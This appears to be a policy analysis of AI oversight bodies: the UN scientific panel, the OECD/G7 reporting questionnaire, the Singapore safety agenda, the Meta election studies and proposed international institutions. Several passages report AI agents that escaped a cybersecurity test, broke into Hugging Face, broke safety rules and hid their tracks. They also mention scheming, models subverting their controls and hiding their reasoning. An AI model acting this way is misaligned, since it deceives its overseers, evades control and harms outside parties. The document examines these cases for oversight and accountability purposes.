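The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release accompanying its brief. The immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The other, which the panel calls "more insidious and grave", is that current training methods can leave agents with aims nobody gave them, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and cover their tracks. Passages from the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explain why the panel thinks the second problem is worse. Developers can often fix a system that fails through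 incompetence by making it more competent, but greater competence may only help a system with the wrong goal pursue that goal.

Three of the Umeå researchers disagreed. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system worked exactly as built. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any norms, they say, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, the panel has treated corporate negligence as a technical mystery and neglected the existing remedy of holding the company liable.

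The critics also object to how the panel interprets the agents' messages. The panel wrote that agents had "willingly" risked getting no reward for the sake of the group, and compared some of their reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. The critics reply that a language model produces text that is plausible given its training data and the input, so its messages are poor evidence of what it intended.

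Some of this criticism is unfair. The panel does say that OpenAI neglected basic security, and the brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It also discusses liability, though mostly the difficulties, such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. The panel also says that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. The critics have a stronger case when they complain that it does not always use them that way.

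Neither side can settle the matter from published documents. To find out whether training taught the agents to cheat, an investigator would want to know what OpenAI rewarded, and then train similar agents with different rewards to see whether the cheating stopped. To find out whether OpenAI was negligent, an investigator would want to know who approved the test environment and whether anyone had warned them about it. The information needed to answer both questions is inside OpenAI. The panel could have made this point forcefully, since it had just written that outsiders depend on developers' goodwill. In its press release, the panel instead called for new safeguards and "system-level assurance", and did not identify any record that it needed and could not get.

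### Independence from companies

Some of the panel's members work for AI companies, although they serve "independent of any government, company or institution", according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA, names two of these members: Joëlle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health.

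Barral serves in a personal capacity, so she does not represent Google on the panel, but this does not mean Google has stopped paying her. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, uses company staff only as reviewers. Panel members like Barral are useful because they know what records a developer keeps and can tell colleagues when a public claim sounds odd. But they presumably owe their employers confidentiality, so they may know the answer to a question and be unable to give it. Their presence on the panel does less to open up private research than one might hope, and critics can still object to it.

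Other scientific bodies handle this problem in ways the panel could copy. Tucker and colleagues mention the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee review them. The preliminary report contains no members' declarations. The Umeå researchers want the panel to publish them and to set up a committee with rules on when members must stand aside. The committee and its rules matter more, because publishing a conflict of interest does not remove it.

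Tucker and colleagues raise a similar complaint about money. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund they describe as rooted in technology wealth, but it does not give the amounts or any conditions. They say none of this is evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the project either, since Dignum, one of the group, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

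On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, the British newspaper Byline Times alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the panel assesses (Ahmed, 2026). The newspaper said the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after its reporting on these ties.

A link to someone who once funded a company is weaker than a job at that company, and the panel had already publicly named its members' employers and its own donors. The brief also does not read like a favour to OpenAI. Even so, "conflicts" could mean anything from a distant grant to a serious financial stake, and readers could judge for themselves if the panel published its declarations of interest. The panel does not seem to have changed its rules since.

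### Independence from governments

Governments can influence the panel in several ways. They appoint its members, make up three of its four named donors, and can change or end its mandate. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, part of the UN Secretariat, helped review the candidates, coordinates the panel's staff and raises its funds. It also has its own policy aims. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between this office and the scientific work. Some separation already exists. The three people who helped draft and edit the preliminary report came from the United Nations University and answered to the panel on its content, and members have promised not to take instructions from any government.

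Supporters often compare the panel to the IPCC, but governments have much less control over the AI panel's text. The Umeå researchers call line-by-line approval of summaries the IPCC's most serious independence problem, and thought it unclear whether states could filter the AI panel's reports in a similar way. However, the resolution contains no approval step, and the panel states that it "exercised full discretion" over what went into the preliminary report. Readers can't verify that claim, but a three-month schedule would have left little time for so many delegations to negotiate the wording.

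This freedom makes the panel's report easier for governments to dismiss. A government that has approved every sentence of a climate summary cannot easily disown it later, but any government can dismiss the AI panel's report as the opinion of 40 people. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

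By forgoing line-by-line approval, the panel also gave up the record of disagreement that this process tends to produce. The Assembly wanted an independent scientific body, and the panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement. Yet its preliminary report expresses a "broad consensus", with a note that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues say that this smooths over disputes readers ought to see. The report does describe wide disagreements among outside experts, for instance over whether AI will barely affect economic growth or transform it, but it does not show where the panel's own members differ. The interim International AI Safety Report, by contrast, recorded Ireland's disagreement in a footnote.

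The comparison with the IPCC fails at a more basic level on access to private research. The IPCC also relies on existing research and has no power to compel anyone. It can work without that power because universities and public agencies measure the climate and publish the data, so scientists can still measure sea temperatures if an oil company hides its research. In AI, private companies hold much of the data, and nobody outside OpenAI can count how often an unreleased model broke its instructions. The UN has nonetheless given its AI panel roughly the powers that suit climate science.

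### The proposed dialogue with developers

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers one idea for getting frontier developers to talk. It calls "structured dialogue" between them, governments and scientists critical. Such talks already take place at AI summits, in standards bodies, at the OECD, among AI safety institutes and in the industry-run Frontier Model Forum, but the panel finds each venue "thematic, partial and ad hoc". A UN platform could host the conversation continuously and include every country, without replacing the existing venues.

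The panel's proposal is only two bullet points long and does not say whether developers would bring any data, who would choose the questions, or what would follow if a company stayed away. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it has to be somewhat vague, but it could have described how such a platform might work without recommending it. Concerns about secrecy and national security already make companies cautious, and including every country could make them say even less. A large open forum might be a good place to ask why no two companies report incidents in the same way, but it would be a poor place to discuss the incidents themselves.

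The UN's existing forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an even weaker source of information. It meets once a year for up to two days, and the United Nations says it is "not a regulatory or enforcement body". The programme for its first full session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, included the preliminary report and subjects ranging from computing capacity to human rights and open-source software. Under the resolution, the formal product of each session is a summary drafted by the two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York in 2027, will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

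Companies have a more prominent place in another UN venture, the AI for Good Global Commission, convened by the UN and the ITU. It was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva the day after the session there. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* reports that its members include the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, Microsoft's president and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A scientific panel would want to question these company leaders, but the commission brings them in as partners. Its stated agenda was stronger AI infrastructure, faster progress in health, education, food security and disaster response, and "trust and safety".

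That may be deliberate. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans to spread AI in poorer countries depend on private companies for investment and technical help. If so, the UN has a reason to avoid antagonising those companies over their internal records. Even if nobody on the panel is biased, officials who need a company to build data centres will be less eager to demand its incident logs.

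After the September brief, Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage with the panel, dpa-AFX reported. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Verification would require a kind of access the panel has never had.

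The General Assembly can revise the panel's terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. It could add a procedure for receiving confidential evidence, ask the panel to publish the questions that companies decline to answer, and invite governments to share what their own AI institutes have learned, as far as their agreements with companies allow. None of these changes would need American consent, although publishing the unanswered questions would work much better if American companies cared about being named.

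## The G7 and OECD reporting framework: companies answer a common questionnaire

Since 2025, the OECD has sent AI companies a common questionnaire about how they manage the risks of advanced AI, and it publishes their answers in full. Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report uses such a questionnaire. Companies choose whether to take part and how much to say, and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true.

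### From Hiroshima to the OECD

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven rich democracies and the EU, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), G7 ministers adopted a policy framework in December 2023, which included guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI and a code of conduct for its developers. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping to develop technical standards.

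In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how companies applied its code of conduct, and it asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer and launched the final version on 7 February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that helped develop it, according to the OECD's call for participants. These companies know better than most officials what a developer can answer, but they had little reason to suggest the questions they would least want to answer.

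### The questions and the rules

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and what it does for the wider public.

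Some of the questions are pointed, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff and how it limits access to the weights of unreleased models. But most are about practices, and none requires a test result. A company can complete the part on incidents without mentioning any, and it never has to say which models it uses only internally.

Version 2.0 came out on 28 May 2026. It separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI, so each can focus on the questions that fit its role. It also adds questions about AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD post by three of its staff, points out that this makes the answers easier to count.

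A company fills in the form online, answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. It must report again at least once a year. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that officials check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report under the company's name and adds the company's logo to a page of participants.

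Companies must leave out anything confidential or proprietary, according to the disclaimer on the OECD's list of reports. This is sensible because the reports go online unedited, but it also lets companies withhold whatever they choose to treat as secret. The OECD may also request supporting information that it will not publish. In principle, this gives it a private channel to companies, which the two expert panels lack. But the rules do not specify what the OECD would do with this information, and it is hard to see what the channel is for, since officials do not assess substance.

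### Who has reported

Organisations published 25 reports under the first version, all in 2025. Under version 2.0, the OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported both times, and apparently Google did too. Amazon reported only in 2025, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined in 2026. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI have never reported.

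Chinese developers are missing too, but they seem to be ineligible. To take part, an organisation must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues point out that this rule may also exclude organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates.

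Many participants, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, are far from the frontier of AI development. Nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japan, which had started the process. No French organisation reported that year, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Governments seem to be good at recruiting companies from their own countries, but this has not brought in the American developers that stayed away.

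The OECD (2026) announced at that launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report using the new version. Fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and the Japanese group SoftBank were among those that had not yet reported. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but the deadline is now 15 January 2027.

### Two answers about testing

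One question in the first version is how companies test whether a model is fit to move beyond development, for example by red-teaming (trying to make the model misbehave). OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in several paragraphs. The company says it uses both people and automated methods, and that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. They had access to versions from different stages of training over several months. OpenAI also says it has worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming (pursuing hidden aims), and METR tested how well the model could work on its own and do AI research.

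The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic answered 36 of the 39 questions wholly or partly in this way. The OECD accepted the report because no answer was left blank.

Outsiders can check some of what OpenAI wrote. METR and Apollo could confirm that they tested o1, and the two government institutes could confirm that they worked with the company. The GPT-4o figures are harder to check, because a reader can only compare them with the model's system card, which OpenAI also wrote. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the red-teaming was "rigorous", as OpenAI says, or which problems the testers found that the company accepted. This answer also doesn't set a standard that a model has to meet or give an example of a model that fell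 short.

Little in the companies' answers seems to have been new. OpenAI refers readers for the details of its main examples to system cards it had already published. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had also published an update on the safety commitments it made at previous summits, which covers some of the same material. An Anthropic document on the company's voluntary commitments uses some of the headings that its answers refer to, and names the G7 code as a related commitment.

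Any new information is most likely to be in the few answers that Anthropic wrote out. The company says, for instance, that all new staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and that it has signed an agreement with other developers to share information about threats. These are modest facts, but an outsider could check the second with the other signatories.

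Another of OpenAI's answers is less reassuring now than when the company gave it. Asked when it tests models in secure environments, OpenAI said it did so particularly for unreleased models, and that it restricted access, kept logs and monitored the systems. In the summer of 2026, its agents got out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face. The answer may well have been accurate at the time, and it covered only "certain types of testing". But a customer who read it in 2025 could not have known how well the isolation worked, and the OECD had no duty to find out.

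### What the OECD concluded

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed 20 of the first reports. According to its summary, many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help them understand how a model behaves. However, with only one round of reports, the OECD had no earlier answers to compare them with and relied on companies' own descriptions of any improvement.

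Outside readers noticed that the reports varied considerably. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed this partly to the unstructured form. He also noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If they are right, some of the good practice reported in these voluntary submissions may result from the law.

Version 2.0 has already produced more useful figures. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, another staff post, found that 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. An assessment of the model alone could easily have missed the danger in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents coordinated through an internal tool.

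These counts give every organisation equal weight, so RATP counts as much as OpenAI. They also measure what organisations chose to describe, so one that assesses its agents thoroughly but forgets to mention it would look worse than one that does the minimum and describes it well.

Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 of the first-round reports, were more critical than the OECD. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on its models, so answers to the same question could be about different things.

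Some of the companies with the most to report were among the least forthcoming. Bogen and colleagues list the length of each report: Microsoft wrote 60 pages, OpenAI 30, Google 28 and Anthropic 10. A German consultancy with fewer than ten employees wrote nine. Length is a crude measure, and Anthropic publishes a great deal elsewhere. But a company can rewrite its web pages at any time, so a link to one is a poor record of what it was doing in April 2025.

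The Brookings Institution, which published this review with the Center for Democracy and Technology, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One of the review's writers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. Readers might therefore discount the review's praise a little, such as its claim that the framework is a "significant advancement", but these ties give less reason to doubt its criticisms of the reports.

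### For and against the framework

Common questions let customers, researchers and rival companies compare answers, and anyone can see when an answer is missing or empty. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the form can also help a company sort out who is responsible for what and spot gaps in its own procedures. Hector de Rivoire of Microsoft went further at the 2026 launch, calling structured information-sharing indispensable to "our collective resilience", according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. The framework's low cost is another advantage, though it is low partly because the OECD demands so little.

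The same article describes the first year's 25 reports as a modest result. Companies also choose whether to report, so the reports may overstate how careful the industry is. The OECD has responded by simplifying the form, which its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said was meant to encourage smaller firms with fewer resources. That may work, but a lack of staff was not the reason Meta stayed out.

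Defenders can reply to criticism about verification that the OECD designed the framework to document and compare companies' approaches, and never claimed to evaluate them. Companies attest to their answers in public, which gives them some reason not to lie but no reason to be specific, and a vague answer can hardly be false. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the Transparency Index that scores companies from outside, gave OpenAI zero for a general description of how it acquires training data. The OECD would have counted the same text as a complete answer.

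Bogen and colleagues propose that each company state which parts of its report an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place, and what it found. This would cost the OECD almost nothing, and readers could see how much of a report has not been independently checked. They also suggest more specific sub-questions, such as whether a safety team is independent of the people who sell the product.

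The OECD may remove a company from its page of participants if its report is more than a year old, if the company gave inaccurate information, or if it acted inconsistently with its report. The age limit should be easy to enforce. Amazon's only report, for example, turned a year old on 31 October 2026. But the rules do not make anyone responsible for checking the other two conditions, and losing a logo on an OECD web page would matter little to a large developer.

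Tougher rules might drive companies away, since the OECD, unlike the EU, cannot compel them to answer. Bogen and colleagues write that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to ranking or scoring the reports. They would rather strengthen the incentives by having governments count a meaningful report in a company's favour when awarding contracts. That could matter a good deal to companies that want government business, but it would mostly reward good writing unless officials also asked to see the evidence behind the report.

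## Research projects with companies: the Singapore agenda and the Facebook election studies

The OECD's questionnaire lets companies describe their own work. Researchers can also work with a company directly, by agreeing with its staff on what needs study or by analysing its data. Singapore has tried to get AI researchers from rival companies and countries to agree on an agenda for safety research. The best test of research on company data comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on both platforms during the US presidential election.

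### How Singapore produced its agenda

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss which problems in AI safety most need research. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, prepared a draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, including some by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants then commented on the draft in writing and in person over several rounds.

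The list of contributors includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as from Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories, but none from Chinese companies. Chinese companies took part in a second meeting in May 2026, which drew participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei as contributors, alongside staff from the large American developers. Few other bodies have involved companies from both countries. The OECD's questionnaire, for example, has drawn no Chinese developers.

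But neither list names a US federal agency as anyone's employer. The 2025 contributors took part in a personal capacity, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the document does not commit OpenAI to anything.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the 2025 edition, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit that year had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The Singapore meetings partly support this view, since people from rival companies and states were able to agree on a list of research topics.

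### Priorities without a ranking

The Singapore Consensus groups research priorities without ranking them. The 2025 edition sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse. It also identifies urgent topics under seven policy headings, such as cyber misuse and child safety, but does not rank the headings. The contributors acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to prioritise the research.

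This probably made the document easier to agree on, but it limits its influence. A government that can fund only one research programme gets little help in choosing it, and a company can claim to follow the agenda without changing what it already does.

The 2026 edition is more useful as a guide to what outsiders cannot study. Its contributors write that developers use their most capable models internally first, "without external oversight". They want basic measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, such as how companies divide the work between people and models, and how often models subvert the controls on them. They also think established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and want to know what happened inside the companies that didn't use them.

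Nobody can answer these questions properly without company records. Some contributors to the Singapore agenda work for the companies that hold those records, so the group could have asked those companies for a first set of figures. Instead, the contributors end by asking policymakers to set up better reporting by frontier developers. That may be the right request, but in making it they concede that a shared agenda will not produce the data.

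### Why competitors might share safety findings

Both editions argue that companies have "areas of mutual interest", where they can share safety work without helping a rival much. The contributors cite Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. An accident caused by one company's AI could turn the public against all of them, and many safety findings give little commercial advantage. The contributors suggest that companies could share methods for evaluating risks, thresholds for unacceptable danger, ways of verifying commitments, and incident reports.

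The argument works well for test methods. A company that publishes a good test for dangerous biological knowledge loses little, and it gains if its competitors find problems before release. The argument is weaker for incident reports. A frank report benefits the whole industry, but the company that writes it is embarrassed and may lose customers, so each company would prefer the others to go first. Aircraft makers have the same incentive, but a crash is hard to hide, and governments investigate it whether or not the manufacturer wants them to.

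The contributors also became more cautious between the two editions. In 2025 they defined these areas as research and information that developers would consider it in their own interest to share widely. In 2026 they referred to work with "minimal downside risks" and made an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Low risk alone gives companies little reason to share their work, and they will usually decide for themselves which intellectual property is sensitive.

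Better technology could make sharing less risky for companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes "double-blind" outside tests, in which the testers cannot access a model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. The company would have less reason to fear theft and would find it harder to train the model to pass the tests. Features built into computer chips might also let a company prove what it was running without revealing how the model works. The contributors acknowledge that companies have not adopted much of the secure testing that is already possible, so the obstacle is at least partly a lack of will.

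### What followed from the agenda

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a notice from Singapore's AI safety institute, calls the agenda a "living document". So far the agenda has led mainly to further publications, including a 2026 edition released in July with a companion report on AI agents. The companion report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

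The companion report is the more likely of the two to contain new information from inside companies, because its writers consulted developers about their practices. But they describe their sources as research papers, developers' documentation and risk frameworks, and official standards. Company staff who commented on the drafts may have added information found in none of these documents, though readers cannot tell where.

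The first meeting does not seem to have led directly to any joint experiment, shared dataset or company disclosure. Government AI institutes test models together, but that is a separate effort. This may disappoint anyone who hoped the meeting would open up private research, though that was never quite Singapore's aim. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange*, a page by the Singaporean agency behind the meetings, emphasises making the best use of limited research resources. The agenda may yet influence what funders pay for, and it keeps American and Chinese researchers in touch, but neither requires companies to reveal anything.

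### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Meta went much further in 2020. Before the election, its researchers approached Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had worked on an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data. Those two, not Meta, then picked 15 more academics.

The academics had real influence over the research. Andrew Guess, lead author of two of the first papers, told Princeton SPIA (2023) that the academics helped decide which data to collect, which questions to ask and how to design the experiments. According to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, a statement from UT Austin's Moody College of Communication, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the writing. Meta covered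 the costs of the research but, according to its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), did not pay the academics.

Meta's staff still made the changes to the platforms, handled the raw data and co-wrote the papers. To reassure outsiders, the project let Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the process and comment on it publicly.

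In each experiment, the researchers randomly chose some of the users who had agreed to participate and either changed what they saw or had them take a break from the platform. They used surveys and activity records to compare this group with the other participants.

| Change | Participants | Duration | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of an algorithm's selection | More than 20,000 users on each platform | Three months | More political and untrustworthy content, less uncivil content; no detectable change in polarization |
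| No reshared posts | More than 20,000 Facebook users | Three months | Less political news and lower political knowledge; no detectable change in polarization |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | Three months | No measurable effect on polarization |
| Account switched off | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | Six weeks | Less political participation, mainly online; little or no change in polarization |
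| No political advertisements | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users | Six weeks | No detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout |

The academics also did non-experimental research on what people saw. UT Austin (2023) reports that the audience for many political news links was mostly conservative or mostly liberal, and that few links reached both groups equally.

These experiments are better evidence than outsiders could have produced alone. But they lasted only weeks or months and changed participants' feeds without changing those of most of their friends, so they cannot show what Facebook has done to American politics over two decades. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, for instance, shows what happened when some users stopped seeing political advertisements, but much less about what would happen in an election where nobody saw any.

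The results also took a long time to appear. The first four papers came out in July 2023, when Columbia Journalism Review reported that another twelve projects were due soon. Of the six papers in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one appeared in May 2024 and another in December 2024, more than four years after the election.

### Independence by permission

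Wagner's verdict was mostly favourable. In an article in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. He and several of the researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the research. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, Wagner thought Meta had largely kept its promises.

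Yet Wagner did not want others to copy the project. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he wrote that the research was independent, but that this was "independence by permission from Meta". The academics could not have done the study without that permission, and they had no right to another one. In 2024 Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on its platforms.

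A company can influence research it permits even when nobody alters a result. UW–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports Wagner's account that Meta's researchers pushed to finish the experiments on users' feeds, which they expected to show no big effects, before other papers. Because the earliest papers would get the most attention, Wagner thought the push could be read as an attempt to show that Facebook was not harming democracy enough to need new regulation. He concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' overall independence.

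Meta's researchers may have wanted to publish the most rigorous work first, since experiments establish causes better than surveys do. But a company that knows its own data can often guess which questions will have answers that suit it. The academics' contract protected their findings from Meta but gave them less protection against its influence over the timetable.

### The temporary changes to the news feed

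In September 2024, *Science* published a letter in which a group of social scientists criticised the best-known experiment, which showed some users the newest posts first. As Jackson (2024) explains in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, they objected that the study's paper did not account for emergency changes Meta had made to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud.

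The experiment compared people who saw the newest posts first with people who had Facebook's usual algorithm. During the study, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to that algorithm. If the changes reduced misinformation, the second group saw less of it than Facebook users normally would. Showing people the newest posts first would then look worse than it should, and readers might conclude that Facebook's algorithm generally protects people from untrustworthy content when only the emergency version did.

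The researchers stood by their study. They had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time, which was almost the only comparison an experiment in late 2020 could make. Meta's executives had talked publicly about emergency measures before the election, so the company had not hidden their existence. But outsiders could not learn from that alone when Meta used each measure or what effect it had.

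The editors of *Science* took the criticism seriously enough to write in an editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article. Meta had cited the paper in its defence. The project's later study of how misinformation spread on Facebook also partly supported the critics, finding that the spread dropped sharply during periods of aggressive moderation around the election.

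The objection is less damaging to the finding that polarization did not change, because the critics were mainly concerned with what people saw. A comparison with the ordinary algorithm might still have given a different result for polarization too.

To prevent this problem, the academics needed a dated record of every relevant change to the system they were studying, and they needed to include it in the paper. Freedom to publish would not have given them that record. Outside researchers studying an AI company would also need to obtain and publish such a record, since a developer can replace a model, adjust its safeguards or change its monitoring during a study.

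### Building a public model instead

Researchers can avoid asking for permission by building a model themselves. BigScience, a project that Hugging Face coordinated, brought together more than 1,000 researchers to build BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and handles 46 human languages. The French state provided roughly €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer near Paris.

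BigScience published the model, the code, a detailed account of the data, and training logs that included the crashes. It disclosed much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report the following year. In the 2023 Transparency Index, a version of BLOOM scored 53, one point behind Meta's model, which ranked first. Its score was probably limited partly because many indicators concern distribution and use, and a project that gives its model away cannot easily track what people do with it.

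BLOOM gave outsiders only indirect evidence about private laboratories. They could see what it took to train a model of GPT-3's size, and so judge whether a company's claims about costs or hardware were plausible. Training BLOOM caused relatively low carbon emissions, largely because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, so outsiders could infer little from that figure about a company that trains its models elsewhere. BigScience's publications also could not reveal OpenAI's own data, tests or incidents.

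The comparison has also become harder to repeat because a leading model now costs perhaps a hundred times the value of BLOOM's computing grant. A public project with less money can still study how training works in general, but it will probably miss problems that appear only in the most capable models, such as agents that break out of a test and attack another company.

### What would make companies join

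A joint research body might get round the cost by using companies' models instead of building its own. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed one as part of a set of four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities, much as the UN panel now tries to do.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
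- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and make it available to countries that would otherwise go without.
- An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers to work on making AI safer, with plenty of computing power and access to companies' models.

The AI Safety Project would do the most to open private research. It is modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. Governments built those facilities and decide who may use them, but the AI Safety Project would have to obtain its most important equipment, the AI models, through agreements with private developers.

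Ho and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, recognised that fear of theft could stop companies from agreeing. They suggested restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and giving people only the access their research requires. Researchers can often design safety tests with the access an ordinary customer gets, but they need the weights to study a model's inner workings, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

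That last compromise would make it easier for companies to agree, and older models are good enough for much basic research. But the compromise would exclude unreleased models like GPT-6.1 Astra. If a new model has learned to hide its reasoning, a study of its predecessor may not reveal that.

Staffing would be difficult too. Ho and colleagues feared that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that companies might do less safety research if an international project did it for them. Both papers suggest letting company researchers hold a second post at the project. These researchers would probably face the same confidentiality limits as the company staff on the UN panel.

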